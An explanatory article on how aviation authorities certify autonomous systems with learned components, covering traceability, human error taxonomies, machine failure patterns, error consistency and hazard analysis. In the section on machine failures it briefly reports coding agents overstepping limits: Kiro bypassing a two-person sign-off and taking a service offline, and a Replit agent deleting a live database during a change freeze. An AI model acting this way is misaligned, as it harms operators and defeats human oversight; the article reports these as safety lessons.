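# How safety-critical autonomous systems are certified when their failure modes differ from human operators

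## What certification approves, and where the human operator fits

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a machine, a person or an organisation meets the safety rules for a stated activity. In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes these findings in the United States, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares the work with national authorities in Europe.

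An autonomous system makes decisions that a pilot, driver or commander would otherwise make, and it is safety-critical if a wrong decision can hurt people. Many newer systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or obtained by trial and reward instead of writing it out as rules. Authorities have long approved both machines and people, but by quite different methods. Neither method works well for a system that takes over an operator's decisions and makes mistakes no operator would make.

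### Three approvals behind one flight

An ordinary airline flight depends on an approved design, an approved crew and an approved airline.

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. In the United States, Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) governs the procedure, and the maker of an airliner must show that the design complies with Part 25, the airworthiness standards for transport-category airplanes (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). EASA's counterpart to Part 25 is CS-25, which mostly uses the same paragraph numbers. The engineering evidence for compliance consists of stress calculations, failure analyses, laboratory tests, and test flights.

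Pilots hold licences, which the FAA calls certificates. To earn one, a candidate logs a minimum number of flying hours, passes a medical examination and a written test, and then flies a set of manoeuvres for an examiner. Airline pilots return for checks, usually in a simulator, for as long as they fly. Apart from the medical, nobody examines how a pilot's brain or body produces the performance being tested.

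The airline holds an operator certificate, for which the authority reviews its manuals, managers, training and maintenance. The airline is also responsible for the people it puts in the cockpit.

Automatic landing involves all three approvals. According to the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), a public list of design features that applicants may need to raise with the agency, design approval alone generally does not allow an operator to use the function. The operator also needs approval that covers pilot training and maintenance.

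Military authorities run their own systems alongside the civil ones. An air force sets its own airworthiness criteria, qualifies its own aircrew, and may accept a risk for operational reasons that no airline could give.

### The pilot inside the design rules

Certification has never fully separated designs from people, because the people who wrote the design rules assumed a pilot on board. An airliner's safety analysis may depend on the crew noticing a fault and responding correctly. The FAA's *Transport Issues List* (2026) says applicants may have to submit such assumptions for review: how the crew will recognise the failure, what they will do, and what knowledge and skill this takes. These assumptions can be wrong. The list mentions several incidents in which crews failed to switch on the heating for the air data sensors, a mistake that may be catastrophic in severe weather. An applicant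 whose design does not switch the heating on automatically may need an issue paper, the document in which the FAA and an applicant settle a point that existing guidance does not cover.

Some certification rules make sense only if a pilot is flying the aircraft. An emergency autoland system takes control of a small aeroplane, picks a suitable airport and lands there. The FAA warns that parts of such a system may not be able to comply with existing "pilot-centric" rules, and it asks the applicant to identify those rules and the design features that compensate for not meeting them.

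The boundary can also move while the pilot stays in the seat. In October 2026 the FAA proposed special conditions, which are extra rules for a feature the standing rules do not cover, for an automated takeoff system on the Embraer E195-E2 regional jet. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, reports that the conditions deal with allowable runway distances, given possible variations in the speed at rotation, when the nose comes up. Examiners watch for a pilot's skill in rotating at the right speed. When the system is engaged, rotating at the right speed becomes a property of the aircraft, and Embraer has to supply the evidence for it.

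In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA wrote that responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system designer as automation takes over what people did. It can be hard to say exactly what the designer inherits. Smith (2022) points out in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* that we may not understand everything that relying on people involved. Smith's example is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's blood. Older pumps stayed within preset limits, while newer ones are starting to judge whether a requested dose is dangerous, which used to take a clinician. That clinician might also have noticed that the chart belonged to another patient, a check nobody would have listed as part of how the old system worked.

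### From the rule to the line of code

Five documents recur in civil approvals. To see how they fit together, suppose an airliner has a horn that sounds when the aircraft descends below 800 feet without its wheels locked down.

Paragraph 25.1309, numbered the same in 14 CFR and CS-25, is the general rule on system safety. The applicant must show that equipment performs its intended function and that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure is. For the horn, the applicant must work out what happens if it stays silent when it should sound, and if it sounds when it should not. Paragraph 25.1302 requires that trained pilots be able to use the equipment and that the design help them, as far as practicable, to manage reasonably expected errors, such as silencing the horn out of habit.

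Two guidelines from the standards body SAE International explain how to apply these rules. ARP4761A describes the methods of safety assessment. ARP4754B describes how to develop a system, working from requirements on the whole aircraft down to requirements on each item, and how to assign each item a development assurance level. The levels run from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for items whose failure would have no effect on safety. DO-178C, from the standards organisation RTCA, specifies what a software team must do at each level. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, defines the aim of development assurance as confidence that a system performs its intended function and is free of unacceptable unintended behaviour.

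Only the two numbered paragraphs are regulatory requirements. The other three documents are means of compliance, which an authority accepts as one way of showing that a design meets the rules. Learned components cause problems with the means of compliance, but the FAA expects its existing rules on systems and equipment to be adequate for these components, since those rules concern performance and do not prescribe how to build the equipment.

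DO-178C works by traceability. The software team breaks the horn requirement into smaller requirements, writes code for each, and records the links in both directions, so that every requirement has its code and every piece of code has a requirement to explain it. Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C they must run every statement. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "below 800 feet and wheels not locked", three tests are enough:

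- low, wheels not locked: the horn sounds
- low, wheels locked: silence
- high, wheels not locked: silence

If every test passes but one block of code never ran, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the block should not be there. Measuring coverage is therefore a way to look for behaviour that nobody specified, and it works because a programmer wrote each line for a reason.

### Where the chain breaks

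If the horn is replaced with a neural network that locates the runway in camera images, nobody can write requirements for it at the level of pixels. Engineers collect images with known answers and adjust the network's numerical weights until its outputs come close to those answers. The FAA describes the result as a broken link, because the designer can neither derive requirements that describe the learned part directly nor check them against the higher-level requirements. In effect, the lowest-level requirements are the network itself, which may consist of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic.

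Traceability breaks only at the trained network's weights, because there is no human reason behind each one. Once engineers freeze the weights, the model is a mathematical function, and programmers can implement it and trace their code to it in the ordinary way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that such a model responds consistently to similar inputs, so randomness is not the difficulty. Systems that keep learning in service are a separate matter, which the FAA treats as a research topic.

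Code coverage would have exposed the stray block in the horn's code, but it provides no useful information about a neural network. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and processing a single image can execute all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, note that one test case can therefore yield 100% coverage. They also warn that small discrepancies can arise between the model engineers train on powerful computers and the version that runs on avionics with limited computing resources.

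Two industry reports document these concerns. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) covered the certification challenges of machine learning in safety-critical uses. In April 2021, SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*, which the European standards body EUROCAE issued as ER-022. It set out to review the existing software, hardware and system standards, assess whether they are compatible with how people develop machine learning, and outline what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own, which implies that new methods would supplement it rather than replace it. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress ordered in 2018, likewise states that existing practices do not consider the data-driven side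 of machine learning.

Software teams test behaviour, but they also trace and measure coverage, because no feasible set of tests can rule out behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Some people in the industry think the broken chain matters less than this suggests. One speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the implementation, since the pilot does not care whether a neural network is inside. This view has some regulatory support. Paragraph 25.1309 also applies regardless of implementation, and the FAA foresees an industry standard for validating some learned algorithms as black boxes. Without the trace, though, engineers would have to rely on tests alone to find unexpected behaviour.

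The FAA and NASA have explored a different form of argument, called Overarching Properties. The applicant argues that the system has three properties: intent (the specified behaviour is the behaviour people want), correctness (the system does what the specification asks) and innocuity (anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm). The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. An engineer can't point to the parts of a network that no requirement calls for, as they can with lines of the horn's code. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries the approach on a learned system that would need level A.

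### What an examiner infers

No authority can trace a neuron in a pilot's head to a requirement either. Authorities instead license pilots by testing them on a few manoeuvres and inferring the rest of their competence from the results.

An examiner watches a candidate land on one runway with a moderate crosswind from the left. The examiner concludes from this and a handful of other manoeuvres that the candidate can also cope with wind from the right, at other airports, and on a freshly painted runway. The inference is good because examiners know how human skill carries over from one case to the next. They have seen many trainees and were trainees themselves, and the candidate has the same kind of eyes and brain as everyone else who passed. They also know where skill does not carry over, which is why flying on instruments requires a separate rating.

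Suppose a learned landing system passes the same test perfectly. That would not show that it can cope with the fresh paint. In training it may have learned to rely on some image feature that happened to coincide with runways and that no pilot would use, so it might land well on five hundred runways and line up with a taxiway on the next. This example is hypothetical, but in 2024 the FAA listed cataloguing the types of aberrant behaviour in learned systems, so that designers could allow for them, as research still to be done, with a target of late 2025. Flight examiners have had the equivalent for people for decades. EASA's guidance calls for applicants to provide measured bounds on how well a model generalises, so each project has to establish for its own model the ability to generalise that an examiner can assume in a person.

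Licensed pilots do crash, but they mostly err in familiar ways, and the checklists, the training and the second pilot exist because of those errors.

### A tool or a candidate

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA treats learned systems as part of the design rather than as operators. One of the roadmap's seven principles is to "treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." An AI system may perform autopilot functions, but it cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, the discipline of how crew members work together. The FAA gives two reasons. Talking about a machine as if it were a person blurs who is responsible, and the agency wants the designer and developer to be responsible. Such language also encourages pilots to expect human malfunctions, when the machine's modes and malfunctions "are notably different". The Air Current found no real surprises in the document and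 saw it as aligned with an emerging industry consensus.

Other proposals would instead license machines, with an authority examining an autonomous system much as it examines a pilot. Responsibility is the weaker of the FAA's two objections, since a manufacturer could hold the licence and answer for the system. The difference in malfunctions is more serious, because if a machine fails in different ways from a person, an examiner using a test designed for people would check the wrong things.

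But the same difference also causes a problem for the view that the system is a tool. Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and the FAA concedes that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. Calling the system a tool establishes who is responsible for it, but not what evidence the authority should accept.

### FAA policy since the roadmap

The FAA has moved slowly on that question. The roadmap scheduled two draft policies for late 2024, one telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early and one listing considerations for discussion. Position papers on specific uses were to follow in early 2026, and formal advisory circulars had no date. Yet in its lists of 30 March 2026, the FAA still classed AI and machine learning as an "Emerging Technology/Issue", which it defines as having no standards or guidance in place yet. The FAA's *Aircraft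 Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported that month in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA, meanwhile, was moving toward requirements for particular domains.

The standard meant to follow the statement of concerns (ARP6983 in America, ED-324 in Europe) was still a draft when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented it to an FAA meeting that August. Its first issue was to leave out human factors and cover only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, and only up to level C.

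Until general guidance arrives, approval goes project by project through issue papers. A bill before Congress would require the FAA to plan improvements to this process, according to Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one case of project-by-project approval, in which Collins Aerospace built a function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. They were able to treat the function as level D, one step above no safety effect, because the network only makes a recommendation and a licensed pilot decides whether to follow it.

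## Listing the ways people and machines fail

An approval starts with a list of what can go wrong. Analysts rank the entries by severity and designers protect against the worst, so a failure missing from the list gets no protection except by luck. Engineers can list the failures of pumps and wiring from long records of how such parts break. Psychologists have produced a list for people good enough to predict where a crew will slip up, but nobody has an equally good list for learned components.

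### Human error

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, by the British psychologist James Reason, classifies errors by what the person intended. A pilot who means to raise the flaps but grabs the landing gear lever has made a slip. A pilot who forgets the flaps has had a lapse. A mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended, such as shutting down the wrong engine after misjudging which one is on fire. Violations are a separate category, in which people knowingly break a rule, usually without intending harm.

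The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen classified behaviour by how much thought it takes. Skill-based behaviour, such as holding an aircraft's wings level, happens without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of the system. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were in that position during the 1979 accident. They later told Congress that they had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, but nobody had written one for what was happening.

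Reason combined the two schemes in *Performance levels and error types*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*. Slips and lapses belong to skill-based behaviour, while mistakes can be rule-based or knowledge-based. This is useful because each type of error typically occurs under different conditions and has a different remedy.

Slips happen on routine tasks in familiar surroundings, when a person's attention is elsewhere and something about the task has changed. Around 40% of absent-minded slips are what Reason calls strong habit intrusions, in which a person carries out a well-practised routine instead of the intended action. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales tried to drive a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. A height barrier before the bridge might have helped him, but more driving lessons would not have.

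Lapses call for checklists and reminders. James Reason expects omissions to be the most common error, because a person can leave out a step when planning a task, remembering the plan, carrying it out or checking the work.

A rule-based mistake often comes from applying a good rule to the wrong case, as when a doctor diagnoses a child's meningitis as flu during a flu epidemic. Instructors can drill the exceptions, and designers can make them stand out on a display. Knowledge-based mistakes are close to certain in a novel situation, so the remedy is to make improvisation rare and to show people clearly what the system is doing when they must improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *Ecological Interface Design*, ask designers not to force people into harder thinking than the task demands. Violations have more to do with motives than with information, and managers deal with them by supervising people,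 improving morale, or scrapping unworkable rules.

*Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), written for airline readers, repeats Reason's point that mistakes are also much harder to detect than slips and lapses. To the person making a mistake, everything seems to be going to plan, which is one reason to have a second pilot.

Reason insists that errors take recurrent forms rather than occurring at random, and that some situations lead one person after another into the same error. British studies of trains passing red signals found that a large share of cases occurred at relatively few signals, which suggests that hard-to-see or badly placed signals contributed more to the problem than error-prone drivers did. The railway could find and move the bad signals even though nobody could predict which driver would pass one, or when. An authority approving a cockpit also relies on predicting where errors are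 likely to happen.

### How learned components fail

Engineers probably cannot list every way a learned component can fail. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, attributes this to the lack of detailed requirements, because engineers cannot list every departure from the right output without a specification of that output for every input. They do have a catalogue of recurring failure patterns, five of which matter most here.

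The best-known failure is on unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people and vision models on pictures of everyday objects in 65 conditions of blurring, noise and other distortion. They graded each condition by how far it lowered human accuracy. People's accuracy was steadier across kinds of distortion, while a model could do very well on one kind and very badly on another.

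Small changes to an input can also have large effects. Researchers have known for more than a decade that altering pixels by amounts too small for a person to see can change a classifier's answer. Such alterations require an attacker, but milder problems occur without one. Xu and colleagues found that when distortion only moderately reduced human accuracy, people still largely agreed on which pictures were hard, while models made mistakes on different ones. Adelard concludes that testers cannot assume a model that is right on two similar images will be right on an image in between.

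Models also rely on irrelevant cues. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, showed models three numbered objects and asked which was the odd one out. A model that ignored the pictures and always gave the most common correct number would have scored 39%. None of the seven small open-weight models did reliably better than that, and several gave the same number nearly every time. A subtler cue is fine surface texture, which many image classifiers use more than people do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring out fine detail brings models' behaviour closer to people's, which is consistent with this greater reliance on texture.

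Machines also produce confident wrong outputs. Athreya and Malladi also tested 23 commercial models, and fewer than 3% of each model's answers were missing or unreadable, mostly because a content filter had refused the image. Otherwise, the models named an object whether they were right or wrong. The prompts required an answer, but so does a runway detector's output format. In language models, the same problem appears as fluent, plausible falsehoods. Adelard does not think developers can generally eradicate these, so the rest of the system has to catch them.

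The last pattern is pursuing a badly specified goal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Keeping the service running was presumably left out of the stated goal because it seemed too obvious to include.

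Other lists use different categories. Wang and colleagues identified 12 ways in which the interaction between a person and an AI agent breaks down, based on 695 reported incidents. To check for gaps, they reviewed 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the 12 types. This is decent evidence that the list is complete for office and consumer software whose failures are reported in the news, but much weaker evidence for aircraft. The engineer Missy Cummings has proposed a taxonomy that takes its layers from a model of human accidents and places hazards in the oversight, design, maintenance or testing of an AI system. It directs attention to the people around the model, who can be interviewed.

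The human and machine lists differ on five points that matter to an authority.

| | People | Learned components |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the error | Distraction, a change to a routine, a situation with no known rule | Unfamiliar inputs, small changes, misleading cues, a goal that leaves something out |
| How it varies between individuals | People differ, but the same traps catch many of them | Copies of one model err identically; models with different training can differ widely |
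| Whether the agent notices | Often for slips, seldom for mistakes | Seldom, unless designers add a separate check |
| Whether it recovers | Often, with several chances to do so | Seldom, if it makes one-shot decisions |
| Whether observers can foresee it | Usually the form and the place, not the moment | To some extent for a well-tested model in familiar conditions, poorly elsewhere |

Recovering from errors makes a large difference to the outcome. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) calculates that if a person fails at a task 5% of the time and fails to recover 5% of the time, the task fails only 0.25% of the time. This assumes that the second failure is independent of the first. A pilot who misreads a chart and looks again may well read it correctly. But a frozen network produces the same output when given the same image, and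 on a steady approach the next image is nearly the same, so designers have to supply a second source of information to get the benefit of a second look.

Agents that work in many steps can sometimes recognise an error, though perhaps too late. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent from Replit that deleted a firm's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes, and then reported that it had acted without permission.

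### Measuring the overlap

Researchers can measure how far machine errors resemble human ones. They show people and models the same images and record who was right on each, since two observers with equal accuracy may fail on quite different images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces this trial-by-trial comparison back to psychophysics of the 1960s. Some agreement will arise by chance, so the usual measure, error consistency, removes it:

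error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each misname 10 of 200 images. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of the images. If 5 of their errors are on the same images, they agree on 95%, and the formula gives 0.045 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47. It would give 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for overlap no better than chance.

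On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of deliberately unusual images, models scored between 0.15 and 0.45 against people. The average score between two people is a fairer yardstick than the maximum of 1, because people do not score 1 against each other either. Athreya and Malladi used data from ten people who had named objects from black silhouettes. The average pair scored 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

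Xu and colleagues also used a human benchmark, and none of their models reached it. When one person misclassified a distorted picture, that mistake predicted another person's response better than any model's. The scores of older convolutional networks fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. Models trained on images together with text came closest to people.

The models in that study were several years old, however, and the newest ones give different results. Of the 45 models that Athreya and Malladi tested, 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Four of those 34, all commercial models, were also as consistent with people as people are with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The other 30 were less consistent with people, at a median of 78% of the human level, though some came from the same companies and were about as accurate. Machine vision can therefore make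 errors similar to people's, but a model's accuracy and maker don't show whether it does. The test used only 80 silhouettes of objects such as bottles and trucks, which are very different from a runway in rain.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* points out that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people necessarily approaches 0, because there are hardly any errors left to share. This weakness matters particularly for certification. A landing system fit for approval would make very few errors, so the score would give almost no information about the errors that could kill people.

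It is also unclear whether an authority should want a high score. Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable, and an examiner would agree. But a pilot who is supposed to catch the machine's errors can do so more easily if they occur in situations where the pilot would not make the same mistake. If a system mistakes a taxiway for a runway only in haze that also fools the pilot, the error is easy to understand, but the pilot will struggle to catch it.

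### One misplaced runway, two methods

Suppose an airliner has a camera and a neural network that together estimate where the runway is, and an autoflight computer that steers toward the estimate. The hazard is that the estimate is wrong. (The system and the details that follow are invented for illustration.)

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a bottom-up method, in the definition that Gupta gives while summarising a safety framework for machine learning. The analyst takes each part in turn, writes down the ways it can fail, and follows each failure up to its effect on the aircraft. A few rows for the vision system might look like this:

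| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position | Camera loses power | Automatic approach disconnects | Warning to the crew |
| Position stops updating | Processor hangs | Aircraft steers toward an old position | Check on the time of the last update |
| Position always two metres too far left | Knock to the camera bracket | Touchdown left of the centreline | Calibration before flight |
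| Position of a taxiway | Unknown | Aircraft lines up with the taxiway | Perhaps only by looking out of the window |

The method works well for the first three rows because each failure has a physical cause that engineers can study and a remedy they can fit. On the last row, the analyst can fill in the effect but not the cause, because nothing has broken and the network is doing the same arithmetic it did on a good landing.

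In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf objects to using FMEA on AI for this reason. Engineers devised FMEA for parts that fail at random, whereas software failures come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf recommends system-level frameworks such as MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. Adelard agrees that a trained model's failures are systematic in principle, but considers it more practical to treat them as random because nobody can work out in advance which inputs will trigger them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because treating the failures as random may help estimate how often the taxiway error happens but doesn't help fill the blank cell.

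System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, comes from the work of Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and runs the other way. The analyst begins with the accident to avoid and the hazardous state that leads to it, here an aircraft below 200 feet lined up with something other than the runway. Next comes a diagram of who or what controls the aircraft, with which commands and on what feedback. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, if it came when it should not, if it came too early or too late, or if it ended too soon or went on too long. The runway system yields unsafe control actions such as these:

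- The computer does not order a go-around although the camera and GPS put the runway in different places.
- The computer steers toward the reported position when that position is a taxiway.
- The computer hands over control at 100 feet, too late for the pilot to recover.
- The computer stops correcting for a crosswind before the wheels touch.

The analyst then works out how each could happen. For example, the go-around might be missing because engineers switched off the comparison with GPS below 300 feet, where small GPS errors kept setting off false alarms. The camera, the GPS and the comparison would all work as specified, but the aircraft would still land on the taxiway, with a steady, centred display reassuring the crew all the way down. An FMEA would not list this scenario because no part failed, but the STPA analyst can turn it into a requirement about when the comparison must stay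 on.

But STPA does not reveal why the network picked the taxiway, or on which other approaches it would do so. The analyst's worksheet covers all learned failures with a single entry, wrong feedback from the vision system. An analyst may also have little to say about the knocked bracket, so hardware engineers would still want the FMEA. The result depends, too, on what goes into the diagram. If the diagram omits the contractor who labelled the training images, the analysis will miss that contractor's errors. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, stresses decisions on governance, design and deployment along the whole supply chain, and finds that very little effort has gone into formalising hazard analysis at that level.

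### Does error theory transfer?

Reason's categories are useful because they point to causes and remedies. In the blank cell, they would describe the output well enough but wouldn't point to its causes or remedies. Lining up with a taxiway looks like a rule-based mistake, because "aim for the long paved strip" is a good rule applied in the wrong case. Kiro's bypassing of the sign-off looks like a violation.

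If a pilot lines up with a taxiway, an investigator will ask about fatigue, distraction and expectation. A network does not tire over a day of landings. Many networks have a mechanism that engineers call attention, but it is a way of weighting inputs, and conversation cannot use it up. Kiro also has no morale for a manager to raise. Even the distinction between a slip and a mistake does not apply, because drawing it requires comparing what the agent did with what it meant to do. The runway network's output can be compared with its designers' intention, but the network has no intention of its own.

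One part of Reason's theory may transfer better. He proposes a general rule that when people lack the information to act correctly, they fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. A trained model may similarly lean toward whatever was common in its training data. If so, engineers could predict some errors by looking for rare cases that resemble common ones. Observers have a good idea of what is familiar to other people because they have lived in the same world, but what is familiar to a network depends on its dataset and on features that no person chose. Engineers can therefore use Reason's rule as a hypothesis to test on each model, but the railway had much more to go on when it looked for badly placed signals.

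Advocates of system-level methods can reply that they never needed the psychology. STPA treats a pilot and a computer alike as controllers that act on a model of the situation, which may be wrong. The analyst asks what would make the model wrong and what would limit the damage. Human factors specialists have also been moving toward this approach, as the 2021 review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes.

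The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected support the reply. All 12 of their failure types occurred both when people were involved at every step and when the agent worked largely alone. The same model on the same task could fail differently depending on how much it did between human checks. When agents had more autonomy, the failures included harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. An analyst could learn all this without knowing what went on inside the model.

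The reply establishes that the method works for both kinds of controller, but the analyst must still suggest how each unsafe control action could come about. If the controller is a pilot, the analyst can quickly draw many plausible causes from the work of Reason and Rasmussen. If it is a network, the analyst has only the short catalogue above and whatever tests of that particular model have found. This gap also affects the analysis of the people. As Adelard points out, task analysis and the other methods for studying human operators rely on a detailed and accurate description of how the system behaves, with clear criteria for success and failure. When the system contains a learned component, the specialist who studies the pilot may not have such a description.

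## Setting how often each failure may occur

Once the failures are listed, analysts decide how often each one is allowed to happen. Paragraph 25.1309 requires worse failures to be rarer, and the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one accepted way for airliner makers to apply this principle. The method assigns a failure rate to each physical part and a grade to each piece of software, but only a yes-or-no judgment to the pilot.

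### From a function to a number

Analysts start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or worked incorrectly. They do this early, and at the level of the whole aircraft the answers don't depend on how engineers will build each function.

The invented airliner from the last section finds the runway with a camera and a neural network. One of its functions is to steer the aircraft to the runway. If that function stops, the autopilot disconnects with a warning and the pilots fly by hand. If it steers incorrectly, the aircraft may line up with a taxiway.

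Analysts then give each failure condition a severity class based on its effects on the aircraft, the people in it and the crew's workload. The class determines the allowed rate and the development assurance level.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
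| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

These rates are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA may accept a calculated rate twice the given figure for a major condition and three times the figure for the two more severe classes. It does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

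The rate is an average over the working lives of all aircraft of the type. If a condition matters only in one phase of flight, the analyst may not average its risk over the whole flight. The analyst instead divides the probability per flight by one hour, so a catastrophic steering error on landing is allowed to happen about once in a billion flights, however long the flights are.

British officials arrived at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

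The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record, and it warns that the number is not a target for accidents. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) state in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that actual fatal accident rates in commercial flying are within a factor of 10 to 100 of 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose because accidents have many causes, while the limit applies to each failure condition separately.

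### Rates for parts, levels for software

A fault tree connects the allowed rate of a failure condition to the failure rates of the system's parts. The analyst puts the failure condition at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. If any one of several events is enough, the analyst can roughly add their probabilities, but if several must happen together, the analyst multiplies them, provided the events are independent.

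One branch of the FAA's example combines two failures. The first has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours. The second is hidden and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present is 4 × 10⁻³. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹. The design still does not comply, because a separate rule caps the probability of the hidden failure at 10⁻³ when only one more failure would be catastrophic.

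A design is also unacceptable if any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent, which matters a good deal for learned components.

The numbers at the bottom of the tree come mostly from records of how often pumps, sensors and processors break. Software has no such record because it does not wear out. Suppose a programmer mistakenly set the landing-gear warning horn to sound below 80 feet instead of 800. The horn would stay silent whenever a crew descended from 800 to 80 feet with the wheels up. How often that happened would depend on how often crews forget to lower the wheels, which is not a property of the code.

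The FAA separates errors from failures. A mistake in requirements, design or code is an error, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing everything, but they can't do this for a complex system, so they rely on development assurance. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities. Level A is paired with 10⁻⁹ because both apply to catastrophic conditions, not because level A software is claimed to fail once in a billion hours.

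Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects authorities to require both a level and a rate for learned components. A frozen network's errors are as systematic as the programmer's, but its inputs arrive in unpredictable order, and this allows a definition:

failure probability = the summed probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong

Suppose the runway network always errs when low sun glares off wet tarmac, and never otherwise. Its failure probability per landing is 10⁻⁴ for an airline that meets this glare on one landing in 10,000, but 10⁻² for an airline that flies mostly to a rainy coast at dawn and meets it on one landing in 100. Because the probability depends on how the network is used as well as on the network itself, an estimate of it is only as good as engineers' knowledge of the operating domain.

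Pai uses a fault tree to derive a learned component's limit from one such number. The component is part of a system that warns taxiing pilots when they approach a No Entry sign. Losing the warning is minor because the pilots also watch for signs themselves, and the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Assuming two signs per flight, Pai halves this to get a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned component.

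The camera supplies twelve images of each sign. Suppose, more simply than in Pai's design, that one detection is enough. Misses would not be independent from image to image, because twelve pictures of one dirty sign in the same glare are almost identical. Treating them as independent would therefore understate how often the detector misses a sign. A detector that missed half of all images would appear to miss all twelve for only about one sign in 4,096, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly good enough. Pai notes that current guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from an allocated rate, and his method is a first attempt to do so.

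### Counting on the crew

The fault tree has no failure rate for the pilot. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew error, and asks for a judgement instead. The applicant must verify that the aircraft gives the indication the crew needs, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists review the case, with simulator or flight tests if it is complicated. If the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the action as satisfactorily done, which in effect gives the crew a success probability of one. Otherwise, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

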